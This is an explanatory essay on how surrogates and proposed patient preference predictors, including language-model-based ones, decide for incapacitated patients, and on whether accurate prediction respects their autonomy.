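# What respecting autonomy requires of systems that stand in for a person's decisions

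## What does it mean to decide in another person's place?

Surrogate decision-making means deciding for someone who cannot decide for themselves. Its rules are most detailed in medicine, because hospitals face the problem every day. More recently, researchers have proposed software that would do part of the surrogate's job by predicting what the patient would have chosen. The proposal makes an older ethical question more pressing, which is how to respect a person's autonomy, their standing to govern their own life, when another person or a piece of software decides for them.

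In an invented but ordinary case, an ambulance brings Ruth, who is 79 and has chronic lung disease, to hospital unconscious with severe pneumonia. Her doctors could put her on a ventilator in intensive care, which gives her the better chance of surviving but probably means weeks of sedation and a long, perhaps incomplete, recovery. Or they could treat her on an ordinary ward with antibiotics and oxygen through a mask, and keep her comfortable if that fails. They consider both options medically reasonable. Ruth has left no written instructions. A doctor asks her son, Peter, what she would want.

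### Capacity, and how often people lack it

The doctor asks Peter because Ruth lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Definitions vary a little. Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* lists four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's own situation, reasoning about the options, and communicating a choice. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, does not list appreciation separately but requires that the person can retain the information, if only briefly. Under the Act, everyone counts as having capacity until someone shows that they lack it, and an unwise choice alone is not enough to show this.

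A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, a person may lose capacity partly or temporarily, and may lack it for one matter but not another. Someone might be able to choose between two medications but unable to decide about surgery. Assessors also typically demand more of a patient as the stakes rise. *Admission to intensive care*, a paper on treatment decisions for the very old, cautions doctors that a patient who is awake may still lack capacity. A patient without capacity may also talk, object and make up her mind. Schwan insists that such a patient can decide, because deciding is just settling what to do, and people can do that while badly misinformed or confused.

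Incapacity is common in hospitals. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled 58 studies and estimated that 34% of patients in medical settings could not consent to treatment or admission (95% confidence interval 25–44%), compared with 45% in psychiatric settings (39–51%). An earlier analysis by Sessums and colleagues, which Schwan cites, put the figure at 26% for medical inpatients and 2.8% for healthy elderly adults. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a study of acute medical wards, 52 of 195 patients could not consent. Most of these cases were clear-cut, since 38 of the 52 patients were unconscious, unable to communicate, or too impaired to recall their own name or date of birth. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, summarise the evidence as showing that a quarter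 to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity at the time of key medical decisions.

The psychiatric average deserves less trust because the results behind it vary widely. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) concluded that most such patients can make treatment decisions, which is consistent with an average of 45% who cannot. But in one group of studies, the rate of incapacity ran from 10% to 87%. Prevalence figures depend partly on where assessors draw the line. In a single sample of 215 inpatients, a strict cut-off on a standard questionnaire classed under 2% as wholly incapable, while Irish legal criteria classed about 35% as lacking capacity.

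The need is greater near the end of life. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010) used survey reports about 3,746 Americans aged 60 or over who had died between 2000 and 2006. Decisions about treatment had come up for 42.5% of them, and 70.3% of that group, or about three in ten of the whole sample, lacked capacity. Surrogates also make many decisions outside end-of-life care. GeriPal, a website written by geriatricians, summarises a study by Lexy Torke and colleagues of 1,083 hospital patients over 65 who faced at least one major decision. Surrogates took part for 47% of them, and in about half of those cases the surrogate made every decision alone. Many of the decisions concerned operations, procedures or where the patient would go after discharge.

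### Who decides, and by what standard

A surrogate is a person, often a relative, who decides for someone who lacks capacity. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for US states, covers agents the patient appointed, guardians a court appointed, and default surrogates. Default surrogates are usually family members, and they decide when the patient has appointed nobody. Peter would be a default surrogate.

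Ruth could have made his job easier with an advance directive, a document in which a person with capacity states how others should treat them, or who should decide for them, if they lose capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes directives that only name a surrogate from living wills, which give the surrogate instructions or principles to follow. Most people have neither. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of care after severe brain injury, cites a meta-analysis by Yadav and colleagues in which 36.7% of US adults had completed a directive. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* gives a figure of 11.1% for that group. In the 2010 study, 67.6% of the older Americans who needed decisions and could not make them had a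 directive, presumably because old and sick people have more reason to write one.

A directive also has to fit the situation. Funer and Hempeler note that many are too vague to guide the decision at hand, or do not apply to it. English law is strict about the most serious kind: a refusal of life-sustaining treatment counts only if it is in writing, signed and witnessed, and states that it holds even if life is at risk. Where people do leave clear instructions, doctors seem mostly to follow them. In the 2010 study, 83.2% of those who had asked for limited care received it, as did 97.1% of those who had asked for comfort care. (Only five of the ten who had asked for all possible care got it, though ten people is too few to lean on.)

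Medical ethics has a usual order for working through a case like Ruth's, which Funer and Hempeler set out in roughly this form:

1. If the patient has capacity, her current choice settles the matter. Ruth is unconscious, so this is unavailable.
2. If she lacks it, her surrogate follows the wishes she stated earlier, ideally in an advance directive or in planning conversations with her doctors. Ruth wrote nothing, and as far as Peter knows she never discussed ventilators with anyone.
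3. Without stated wishes, the surrogate applies substituted judgement, the standard that tells a surrogate to decide as the patient would have decided. The doctor's question to Peter belongs here.
4. If there is too little to go on even for that, the surrogate falls back on the best interests standard and chooses what would benefit the patient most.

The American Medical Association's code of ethics lists what Peter should draw on for substituted judgement: his mother's views about how life should be lived, how she constructed her own life story, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. For best interests, it lists the pain an intervention causes, its likely benefit, the impairments it may leave, and quality of life as the patient experiences it. Substituted judgement ranks first because it rests on respect for autonomy, while best interests rests on beneficence,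 the duty to do people good. The argument is that if doctors must defer to a competent patient who chooses against her own good, they should keep deferring to her, as best they can, after she can no longer choose. Someone who never had capacity has no autonomous decision to reconstruct, so on the orthodox view only best interests applies.

Legislatures have adopted versions of this order. Under the Utah Code's *Duties of agent or default surrogate* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a surrogate follows the directive and whatever else she can reasonably learn about the patient's goals and wishes, and turns to the patient's best interest only when these are not enough to decide. Even then, she must give primary consideration to what the patient is communicating at the time, in words or otherwise. In England and Wales, best interests is the only governing standard, but the *Mental Capacity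 Act 2005* requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person's decision. A valid and applicable advance refusal has the same effect as if the person had made it now, with capacity. An English surrogate therefore considers much of the same evidence as an American one, but applies a different standard.

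The order is most open to question when the patient is awake and has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who identified deeply with her intellect and declared that nobody should prolong her life if she developed dementia. She now has dementia, no longer minds, and enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin held that her earlier wishes govern because she can no longer act from a sense of who she is. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that many patients with dementia can still value things, even when they can no longer work out how to pursue them, and that the surrogate should then help them pursue the values they have now. Ruth's case has no such conflict, so it is easier to see there what a surrogate is supposed to get right.

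### Outcome, reasons and the act of choosing

Suppose Peter agrees to the ventilator, and Ruth would have agreed too if she had been able to answer. He has reached the outcome she would have chosen, but perhaps not for reasons she would recognise. He may have agreed because he could not bear to be the one who refused, while Ruth would have agreed because her first great-grandchild is due in the spring. Even if he was also thinking of the baby, and so shared her reasons, Ruth did not make the choice herself, because she never heard the options, asked how long the sedation would last, or made up her mind.

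Peter could also reason faithfully and get the wrong answer. He might refuse the ventilator because of his mother's fierce independence, when she would have put up with it for the sake of the baby. And if Ruth were awake and had capacity, she could make a choice that conflicted with her own values, and it would still be her choice.

Disagreements about stand-ins are mostly about what autonomy requires. On the preference-satisfaction view, a decision made for someone respects their autonomy if it gives them what they prefer. On the endorsed-reasons view, the decision must also rest on reasons the person accepts or would accept as their own. Others hold that nothing replaces the person's own act of choosing, so even a stand-in who reached the same decision for the same reasons would be doing something different from what the person does when they decide.

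Authenticity is the fit between what happens in a person's life and their values. Sovereignty is a person's control, through their own choices, over what is theirs to decide. Schwan, who borrows the labels from earlier work by Brudney and Lantos and by Enoch, distinguishes the two with a pair of cases for each. In the pair for authenticity, Pat and Chris both arrive at an emergency room unconscious and in need of a blood transfusion to survive. Pat would consent, but Chris, a Christian Scientist, would not. Schwan is inclined to transfuse Pat and not Chris. Since neither of them is choosing anything, the difference must lie in what they are committed to, which is a concern for authenticity.

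The other pair is Sally and Hugo, who are both on a low-carb diet and running late when a colleague texts to ask what to pick up for their lunch. Sally asks for the salad and Hugo asks for the hoagie. Their deep commitments are the same by stipulation, yet respecting Hugo's autonomy seems to mean bringing him the hoagie. This is a matter of sovereignty, because it is his lunch and he has said what he wants.

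Schwan uses the distinction to explain why capacity matters. A person with capacity will probably choose in line with her commitments, so deferring to her serves both authenticity and sovereignty. If she lacks capacity, deferring to her may serve her sovereignty without serving authenticity. Schwan imagines Dilara, who has moderate dementia, cannot follow the basic details of dialysis, and refuses it because "I'd like my blood to stay in my body". Schwan argues that her refusal is still a real exercise of self-government and gives doctors some reason to hold back, even if other considerations outweigh it. Beauchamp and Childress, in the canonical textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, hold instead that the duty to respect autonomy does not extend to people whose incapacity prevents them from acting autonomously enough. In Ruth's case, there is no present decision to defer to. Peter can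 plainly serve authenticity on her behalf, but it is much harder to say whether anything he does could serve her sovereignty.

### Four roles for a system

Suppose the hospital also has software that could be used in Ruth's case. It might inform Peter, by showing him how similar patients fared on each treatment or by finding a remark in her records about an earlier stay in intensive care. It might recommend the ventilator as the option she would probably have picked. It might set a default, so that ventilation goes ahead unless Peter objects. Or it might act, sending the order to intensive care before anyone has spoken to him. The same prediction could underlie the recommendation, the default and the action, but they differ in how much a person must do to get a different result and in whether anyone weighs Ruth's reasons.

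Real proposals cover most of this range. Annette Rid and David Wendler, whose work Funer and Hempeler review, suggested three uses for a patient preference predictor (PPP), an algorithm that infers a patient's likely treatment choice from data about similar people. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that holds unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values. Under the strong default, Peter would have to give such a reason, not just object. Another proposal would let an algorithm decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate. These roles are probably less distinct in practice, since a frightened relative may treat a recommendation as if it were already the plan.

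The same question arises when the person is conscious. A woman with full capacity who is choosing between two cancer treatments, or two pension plans, may use software that ranks the options by what she seems to care about. The Uniform Law Commission defines supported decision making as assistance, from people the individual chooses, that helps the individual make or communicate a decision. A ranking might help her similarly, or it might leave her with little to do except approve the top option. The question also arises in value learning, which means inferring what people want or value from their choices, ratings or words so that an AI system can act on it. For example, an assistant might learn from a year of its owner's email to decline dinner invitations. It may decline exactly the ones she would have declined, or it may continue a pattern she would disown, because she stayed home that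 year to look after her father. In either case, she never saw the invitations. Unlike Ruth, she could have answered questions about them, but she got the assistant so that she wouldn't have to.

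## How do preference predictors work, and how accurate are they?

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no clinic had adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. So far there are only a handful of designs, one prototype that its makers tested on survey data, and a few experiments with language models.

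### The PPP: asking the population

A PPP starts with a survey. In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) sketched a survey of 110 to 130 questions for a representative sample of adults in a country or region. About 83 would be about the respondents themselves. Some of these cover standard topics, such as age, sex, income and religion, but others cover how healthy respondents feel, how they think about death, which activities they value, and whether they have spent time with someone who lacked capacity. Six more would cover general goals, such as whether respondents would accept a shorter life to keep its quality. For the rest, respondents would consider 10 to 20 scenarios in which they have lost capacity, and say whether they would want treatment and how strongly they feel about it.

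Each scenario specifies how impaired the patient is beforehand, how burdensome and risky the treatment is, what condition it might leave her in, how likely each outcome is, and how long it would last. In one example, a patient who cannot think or communicate at all could have a very burdensome treatment that offers a good chance of returning to good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition, and a slight chance of death. The alternative is always palliative care and death. Some older questionnaires asked instead about particular treatments, such as gallbladder surgery for someone with Alzheimer's disease, without giving the likely outcome. Rid and Wendler rejected that approach because people mostly want a treatment for its outcome.

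Statisticians would then estimate how each personal characteristic, alone and in combination, affects the answers. To use the model, a doctor would match the patient's situation to the survey's categories, enter her characteristics, and get the probability that she would want the treatment. In Ruth's case, the doctor would class the ventilator as a high-burden treatment and estimate her chances of a full, partial or poor recovery. Her age and sex are in her records, but Peter might have to say how religious she is, or how much she fears suffering at the end of life.

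Rid and Wendler concede that each of these steps can introduce errors. Real cases will not match the scenarios exactly, doctors may disagree about whether a treatment counts as moderately or highly burdensome, and Peter may attribute his own religious outlook to his mother. Recruitment could be a more serious problem, because people who refuse to think about incapacity will tend to avoid the survey. They are also the people least likely to leave instructions, so the survey would have the least data on the patients who most need a prediction.

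### From a probability to an answer

In a hypothetical case from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, 90% of the people who resemble the patient prefer option one, 8% prefer option two, and 2% want neither, so the predictor gives option one a probability of 90%. If a hospital follows this prediction for 100 such patients, it treats 90 as they would have wished and ten against their wishes, and it cannot tell from the output which ten.

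The hospital could instead assign the options at random in the same proportions, so that some patients would get option two. But this would match patients' wishes less often, in about 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.08² + 0.02²). A predictor built for accuracy will therefore always pick the most common choice among similar people.

It also follows that more information about a patient improves accuracy only when it changes which choice is most common among similar patients. Suppose ten of the 100 patients had been in intensive care before, and six of those ten prefer option two. Predicting option two for these ten gets six right instead of four, which raises the total from 90 to 92. But if an earlier stay only lowered support for option one from 90% to 70%, the predictor would still pick option one for everyone, and the number of correct predictions would stay the same. The probability it reported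 for those patients would be closer to the true rate, which could help a surrogate decide how much to trust the prediction.

### The autonomy algorithm: mining existing records

In 2018, Lamanna and Byrne proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would need no special survey. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes it as machine-learning software that would analyse data on whole populations, including electronic health records and social media profiles. It would then estimate how likely a particular incapacitated patient is to consent to a given treatment. The inputs could even include posts she had "liked", as evidence of what she prefers.

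Health records have an advantage over surveys because they contain decisions people made about their own illnesses. But those decisions are hard to interpret, and so is social media activity. A patient who agreed to an operation may have had no reasonable alternative, and someone who liked a post about assisted dying may have been supporting a bereaved friend. Coverage would also be uneven. Ruth, who is 79, may well have a thick medical file and no social media profile.

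### The P4: modelling one person

Both designs infer what one patient wants from what other people want. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor (P4) that would draw mainly on the patient's own material. It starts with a large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers would then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. As Earp and colleagues describe it, fine-tuning changes the last few layers of the model's network, so the model keeps its general language ability while its output takes on features of the new material.

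They list several kinds of material that could go into a P4:

- the person's emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with records of past treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with doctors
- answers the person gave, while they had capacity, to questions about hypothetical treatments
- choices from experiments, perhaps in the form of a phone game, that make the person trade one consideration against another
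- answers from relatives and friends about what the person would want, probably collected after the person loses capacity

Developers could also start from a model already trained on population data, which would combine the P4 with one of the earlier designs. They could weight some material more heavily, for example by training the model more times on a medical questionnaire than on a shopping history.

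When asked about a treatment, the P4 would predict which option the patient would choose, how certain she would be, and how strongly she would feel about it. It would also predict her process preferences, such as how far she would want her family involved in decisions about her care. Earp and colleagues illustrate the difference from a PPP with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A PPP might predict that most young women like S would refuse further tube feeding, while a P4 trained on her own writing might predict that S would probably want it.

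The evidence that a P4 would work is indirect. Language models fine-tuned on the work of particular scholars have imitated their style and arguments, and other models have predicted people's film ratings. Earp and colleagues admit that it is "no small leap" from films to life-or-death decisions, and *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that writing like a patient and predicting her medical choices are different tasks. Language models also tend to sound just as confident when they are wrong, so Earp and colleagues want a P4 to calculate and report its own uncertainty. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they were still working on a detailed prototype and had not formally tested one.

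### How well do relatives predict?

Without a predictor, the doctors rely on a surrogate like Peter. The standard evidence on how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices is a 2006 systematic review, summarised in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). In the 16 studies reviewed, patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations where they lacked capacity, and their surrogates separately predicted those answers. The 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired responses to 151 scenarios, over 90% of which involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Surrogates were correct about 68% of the time.

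Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' treatment preferences no more accurately than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Surrogates who had discussed those preferences with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

Earp and colleagues describe surrogates' accuracy as hovering around chance. That seems too harsh, at least for yes-or-no questions, where chance would be 50%. But chance is also too easy to beat, so a more useful baseline is to guess that each patient wants what most people want. When most people want the same thing, this guess scores well without any knowledge of the individual patient.

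Shalowitz and colleagues made nearly this comparison. From opinion polls and other published research, they derived a simple rule: a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise does not. (In one of the polls, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.) Where a scenario gave no odds, they applied the rule according to whether the scenario described the patient's prospects in positive or negative terms. They tested the rule on the scenarios from the review that had enough data. It was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. On this evidence, surrogates who knew the patient predicted no better than a rule based on what most Americans want.

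Rid and Wendler cite a study of 401 people and their chosen surrogates that had a similar result. They also cite research from many fields in which statistical prediction matched expert judgement in 40% of comparisons and did better in the other 60%. They reason that if a crude average already matches surrogates, a model that adjusts for age, sex and other characteristics should be more accurate than surrogates. This is plausible, but Sharadin's toy case shows that it depends on how often those characteristics change the predicted answer, which nobody had measured by 2014.

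### The Swiss prototype

Starke and colleagues (2025) ran the first real test eleven years later, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They trained models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a long-running study of older adults. The models predicted whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data hospitals are likely to hold in electronic records, and a third also used richer information about what the person valued.

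They tested the models by fivefold cross-validation. They split the participants into five groups, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners, who had guessed what the participants would want.

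It is harder to establish how badly the partners did. In Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast about the study, a host recalls that the partners' accuracy was around 58%, and says that about 800 participants had partners who took part. He puts the demographic model's accuracy above 60% and the personalised model's above 70%. He also says that demographic facts such as age and sex predicted preferences better than people's stated values did, which is odd given the case for personalisation. A host's recollection is weak evidence for exact numbers, though another study of the same survey makes the partners' figure believable.

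That study is Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, who analysed 667 Swiss respondents with partners. On resuscitation, 27.3% of them gave the wrong answer about their partner, while others ticked "I have no idea". If 58% were right and 27% wrong, about 15% did not know. Leaving those people out, partners who ventured an answer would have been right about 68% of the time, which is close to the best model's score. So much of the models' lead may come from the fact that a model always gives an answer and a partner sometimes admits to having none. (These sums mix two different samples, so they are only rough.)

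### Guessing that everyone wants what most people want

A predictor also has to beat the majority guess, which for the Swiss prototype is to resuscitate everyone. The accuracy of that guess equals the share of people who wanted CPR. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) provides the best available figure: 65.2% of 1,469 Swiss respondents aged 58 and over wished to be resuscitated. That figure comes from the 2019/2020 round of the survey. Starke and colleagues almost certainly used the same round, since no other round asked people about their partners' wishes, but their sample was larger and its share may differ by a few points. In the study of couples, the share was 63.3%.

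| Way of predicting the answer on CPR | Correct |
|---|---|
| Partners, as Code & Cure recall it | about 58% |
| Guess that everyone wants CPR, using the couples' share | 63.3% |
| Guess that everyone wants CPR, using the larger sample's share | 65.2% |
| Best model of Starke and colleagues | 70.6% |

Out of 100 people, the majority guess gets about 65 right and the best model about 71. The model makes 5.4 fewer errors than the guess's 34.8, a reduction of about 16%, or about 20% with the couples' figure as the baseline. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the gap between the model and the partners suggests. The demographic model may not have improved on the guess, since "above 60%" could be above or below the guess's accuracy.

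Partners were also less accurate than the majority guess on a question where nearly everyone agreed. In the couples study, 94.6% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them without capacity and doctors thought recovery unlikely. Of their partners, 81.3% predicted the answer correctly, 8.4% predicted it wrongly, and the rest presumably did not know. Among those who made a prediction, about 91% were right, still below the 94.6% accuracy of guessing the majority answer for everyone.

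Guessing that every patient wants what the majority wants would still be wrong for the roughly one third of people who do not want CPR. These patients are the most important for a predictor to identify, because emergency teams generally attempt resuscitation unless someone tells them otherwise. An overall accuracy of 70.6% does not show how many of them the model identified. Two models with the same accuracy could differ greatly in how often their errors would lead to resuscitating people who would have refused or letting people die who wanted to be saved.

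### Tests of language models

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, came closer to testing what a P4 would have to do. The researchers generated 50 synthetic patients from the responses of real patients with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost to the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4 28 of a patient's choices and had it predict the other 20.

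GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3–72.7%). When the researchers picked the 28 sample questions at random, it was right 69.9% of the time. With five sample answers, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance, but it rose to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Accuracy was also higher when the two treatments differed more obviously.

This is somewhat encouraging for the P4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might do better. But the sample answers were to the same kind of questions as those being predicted, which made them much easier to predict from than old emails. Synthetic patients may also choose more consistently than real ones.

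In a study by Park and colleagues, which Earp and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper, language models used an interview with each participant to answer survey questions as that person would. The models were about 85% as accurate as the participants themselves were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have got 68% right. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, because a predictor should not be penalized for failing to foresee that someone will change their mind. But the ratio cannot be compared with the 70.6% from Switzerland, and the questions did not concern medical treatment.

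### What the scores measure

In all the studies of treatment preferences, a prediction counts as accurate if it matches what someone said, or what a synthetic patient was generated to say, about an imagined situation. People's answers can be based on mistaken beliefs. Meier and colleagues also asked their 1,469 respondents how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland is to leave hospital alive after CPR outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the lowest band, 0–25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR for themselves, after adjusting for health, education and other factors. In earlier studies that told patients the odds before asking, most patients declined CPR.

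A model trained on the Swiss answers could therefore predict them perfectly and still recommend CPR for people who would have refused it if they had known the odds. Rid and Wendler anticipated this problem and wanted the PPP survey to inform respondents and correct for common biases before they answered. This would probably also change the majority answer, which is the baseline a predictor has to beat.

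Answers also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Even a flawless record of what Ruth wanted at 75 might not show what she would want at 79. A yes or no to CPR is also simpler than what Ruth's doctors face, since they must decide whether to start the ventilator, how long to continue, and when to stop. Ferrario and colleagues attribute the lack of clinical use to this kind of mismatch. They argue that designers have treated predictors as substitutes for advance directives that supply a few general preferences, and have neglected how decisions unfold over time in a particular ward.

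A predictor's accuracy is hardest to check in the incapacitated patients it is meant for. Earp and colleagues accept that no method can establish for certain what such a patient would have chosen, and they point out that this limit applies equally to relatives' judgments. Surrogates' accuracy is also measured with hypothetical situations, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse at a real bedside, where they are frightened and grieving. Comparing predictors and surrogates on hypothetical questions can therefore be fair to both and still overstate how accurate either would be in a hospital.

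Earp and colleagues suggest a closer test in people who are about to lose capacity. A predictor would use only their earlier data, and researchers would compare its output with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. But the later answer is weaker evidence than it looks. If Ruth goes on the ventilator, recovers and tells Peter he chose correctly, she will be speaking as someone who has lived through it and perhaps met her great-grandchild. She might have answered differently on the day the ambulance came.

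## Is respecting autonomy the same as giving people what they want?

Researchers who test predictors count a prediction as correct if it matches the person's own answer, however the predictor arrived at it. On the preference-satisfaction view, decisions should be judged the same way. If Ruth gets the treatment she prefers, the decision respected her autonomy, no matter who made it, what they had in mind or what evidence they used.

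The view needs two clarifications before anyone can test it. First, Ruth is unconscious, so "what she prefers" has to mean either a preference she held while she had capacity or one she would have now if she had it. Second, if Peter tosses a coin and it happens to pick the treatment Ruth would have wanted, she gets what she prefers, but it is hard to believe that he respected her autonomy. A defender of the view can avoid this result by judging a decision on the chance it had, given the available evidence, of giving her what she prefers. A coin toss between two options has a 50% chance, and a better method has a higher one. On this version, a predictor's accuracy directly measures how well it respects people.

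### The case for the view

Much of the view's appeal lies in what is at stake for the patient. Ruth may spend weeks sedated with a tube in her throat, and Peter's reasons make no difference to what that is like. Suppose one surrogate reasons as the patient would and picks the treatment the patient would want 60% of the time, while another uses a method the patient would find baffling and is right 80% of the time. Over 100 patients, the first surrogate gives 20 more people a treatment they did not want. Most people would presumably choose the second surrogate for themselves.

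Researchers can also check outcomes, at least by asking people who still have capacity, but nobody has a comparable test of whether Peter's reasons were the same as his mother's.

The view also means that nobody has to judge a person's reasons. A patient with capacity may refuse a ventilator for a foolish reason, or without giving one, and her doctors must accept her refusal. It would be odd to demand more of Ruth because she is unconscious. The endorsed-reasons view requires only reasons she would accept as her own, even if they aren't good ones. But somebody still has to decide which reasons she would accept, and a doctor who dislikes her answer might too easily conclude that it wasn't really hers.

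These arguments show that outcomes matter, but perhaps for the patient's welfare and not for her autonomy. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* separates the two with an example in which staff ask a resident with dementia what she wants for lunch. Asking her has value in itself because it lets her exercise her autonomy. Serving what she asks for is also likely to make her better off. If a nurse correctly guessed that the resident wanted soup and brought it without asking, the resident would be just as well fed, but she would not have exercised her autonomy.

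### Who holds it

Hardly anyone defends the view in this bare form. The philosopher Marco Annoni described it as a dominant assumption in the debate about predictors. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), among them the PPP's designers, Rid and Wendler, replied that the idea is implausible and that they know of nobody who seriously argues for it. They think a surrogate respects the autonomy a patient had before losing capacity by following the values and preferences she held or endorsed while competent. They want the P4 to infer these deeper values, not "mere surface choices".

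The bare view has more influence on how people argue for predictors. In their 2024 paper on the P4, Earp and colleagues described simply getting the right answer as one way of respecting autonomy, but noted that critics think the means matter too. In 2025, Earp and colleagues argued that a P4 might connect decisions to a patient's values more accurately than relatives do. They pointed out that relatives often misidentify what patients prefer, citing the review in which surrogates were right about 68% of the time. But that figure measures how often surrogates' answers about treatments matched patients' own, and a surrogate could understand a patient's values very well and still give the wrong answer about dialysis.

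*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) distinguishes using a standard to judge whether a decision is good from using it to reach one. A researcher can therefore compare predictors by accuracy without accepting the bare preference-satisfaction view, because they can still hold that a good decision requires more than the right outcome. But someone who recommends a predictor over a relative solely because it is more accurate accepts most of that view, because they assume that nothing important is lost without the relative's judgement.

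### Wanting things for other people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions, hopes and fears. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. Suppose a friend of Parfit's hears the story and quietly helps the stranger's career. The friend has satisfied Parfit's strong and sincere preference, but has not respected his autonomy, because the stranger's career was not part of his life or his to decide.

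A defender can reply by restricting the view to preferences about one's own life. On one version, an event is part of someone's life if they help bring it about or it affects them. The stranger's success would count if Parfit had coached her for years, or if she later used it to help him. Ruth's ventilator counts too. This restriction does not make Peter's reasons relevant, and a defender can even use it to exclude them, since they are neither something Ruth does nor something that happens to her.

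However, the same line may exclude process preferences, which concern how decisions are made for oneself. Suppose Ruth cared a great deal that Peter, not a hospital committee, should decide for her. If the treatment would be the same either way and she never wakes up, it is hard to see how the choice of decision-maker affects her. Yet that choice seems to be as much her business as the ventilator is. If the defender therefore counts it as part of her life, then how people decide for her matters, and she might equally prefer that they decide on her own reasons. A person's reasons would then matter too, but only if that person wants surrogates to follow them.

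The view needs a further restriction, because people can have preferences about their own lives that nobody has to satisfy. In *Aintree v James*, a 2013 case about life-sustaining treatment, Lady Hale of the UK Supreme Court wrote that "We cannot always have what we want". As 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Case* records, she added that an incapacitated patient's wishes, like a fully capable patient's, need not prevail. If Ruth were awake, she could refuse the ventilator, but she could not make her doctors give her a treatment they thought useless. So the defender has to limit the view to options that are the person's to choose among. That requires an account of sovereignty, but it still doesn't address reasons.

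### When there is no preference to find

Ruth never discussed ventilators with anyone, and she may never have formed a view about them. If she didn't, there is no preference for Peter to discover. A predictor would still produce a percentage for her. Its defender has to say that it estimates what she would have chosen, which is also the standard for substituted judgement on the interpretation that Phillips and Wendler (2014) describe as the usual one.

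Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, object that this standard is "indeterminate in content". It does not specify how competent to imagine the patient, or what else to imagine about her outlook and situation. Broström lists several ways to fill the gap, and for Ruth they might give different answers:

- what she would have decided when she last had capacity, perhaps breathless and frightened in the ambulance
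- what she would have decided at the height of her powers, perhaps at 50, when she was fiercely independent and had no great-grandchild on the way
- what would have been characteristic of her, given her general personality
- what she would decide under favourable conditions, knowing the facts and having thought them through

Better data about Ruth would not settle which answer to use, because two people could agree on every fact about her and still be answering different questions.

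An older objection, which is easier to answer, is that if Ruth had capacity she would be less ill, and so would not need the ventilator. Some philosophers have responded with possible-worlds semantics, a formal method of assessing "would have" claims by considering alternative situations. *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* accepts that this may solve the logical problem, but argues that the proposals so far show too little understanding of the moral basis of substituted judgement. Broström makes the related point that the right way to describe the imagined situation depends on why a choice the patient never made should matter morally. The preference-satisfaction view does not explain this, since it says only that preferences should be satisfied.

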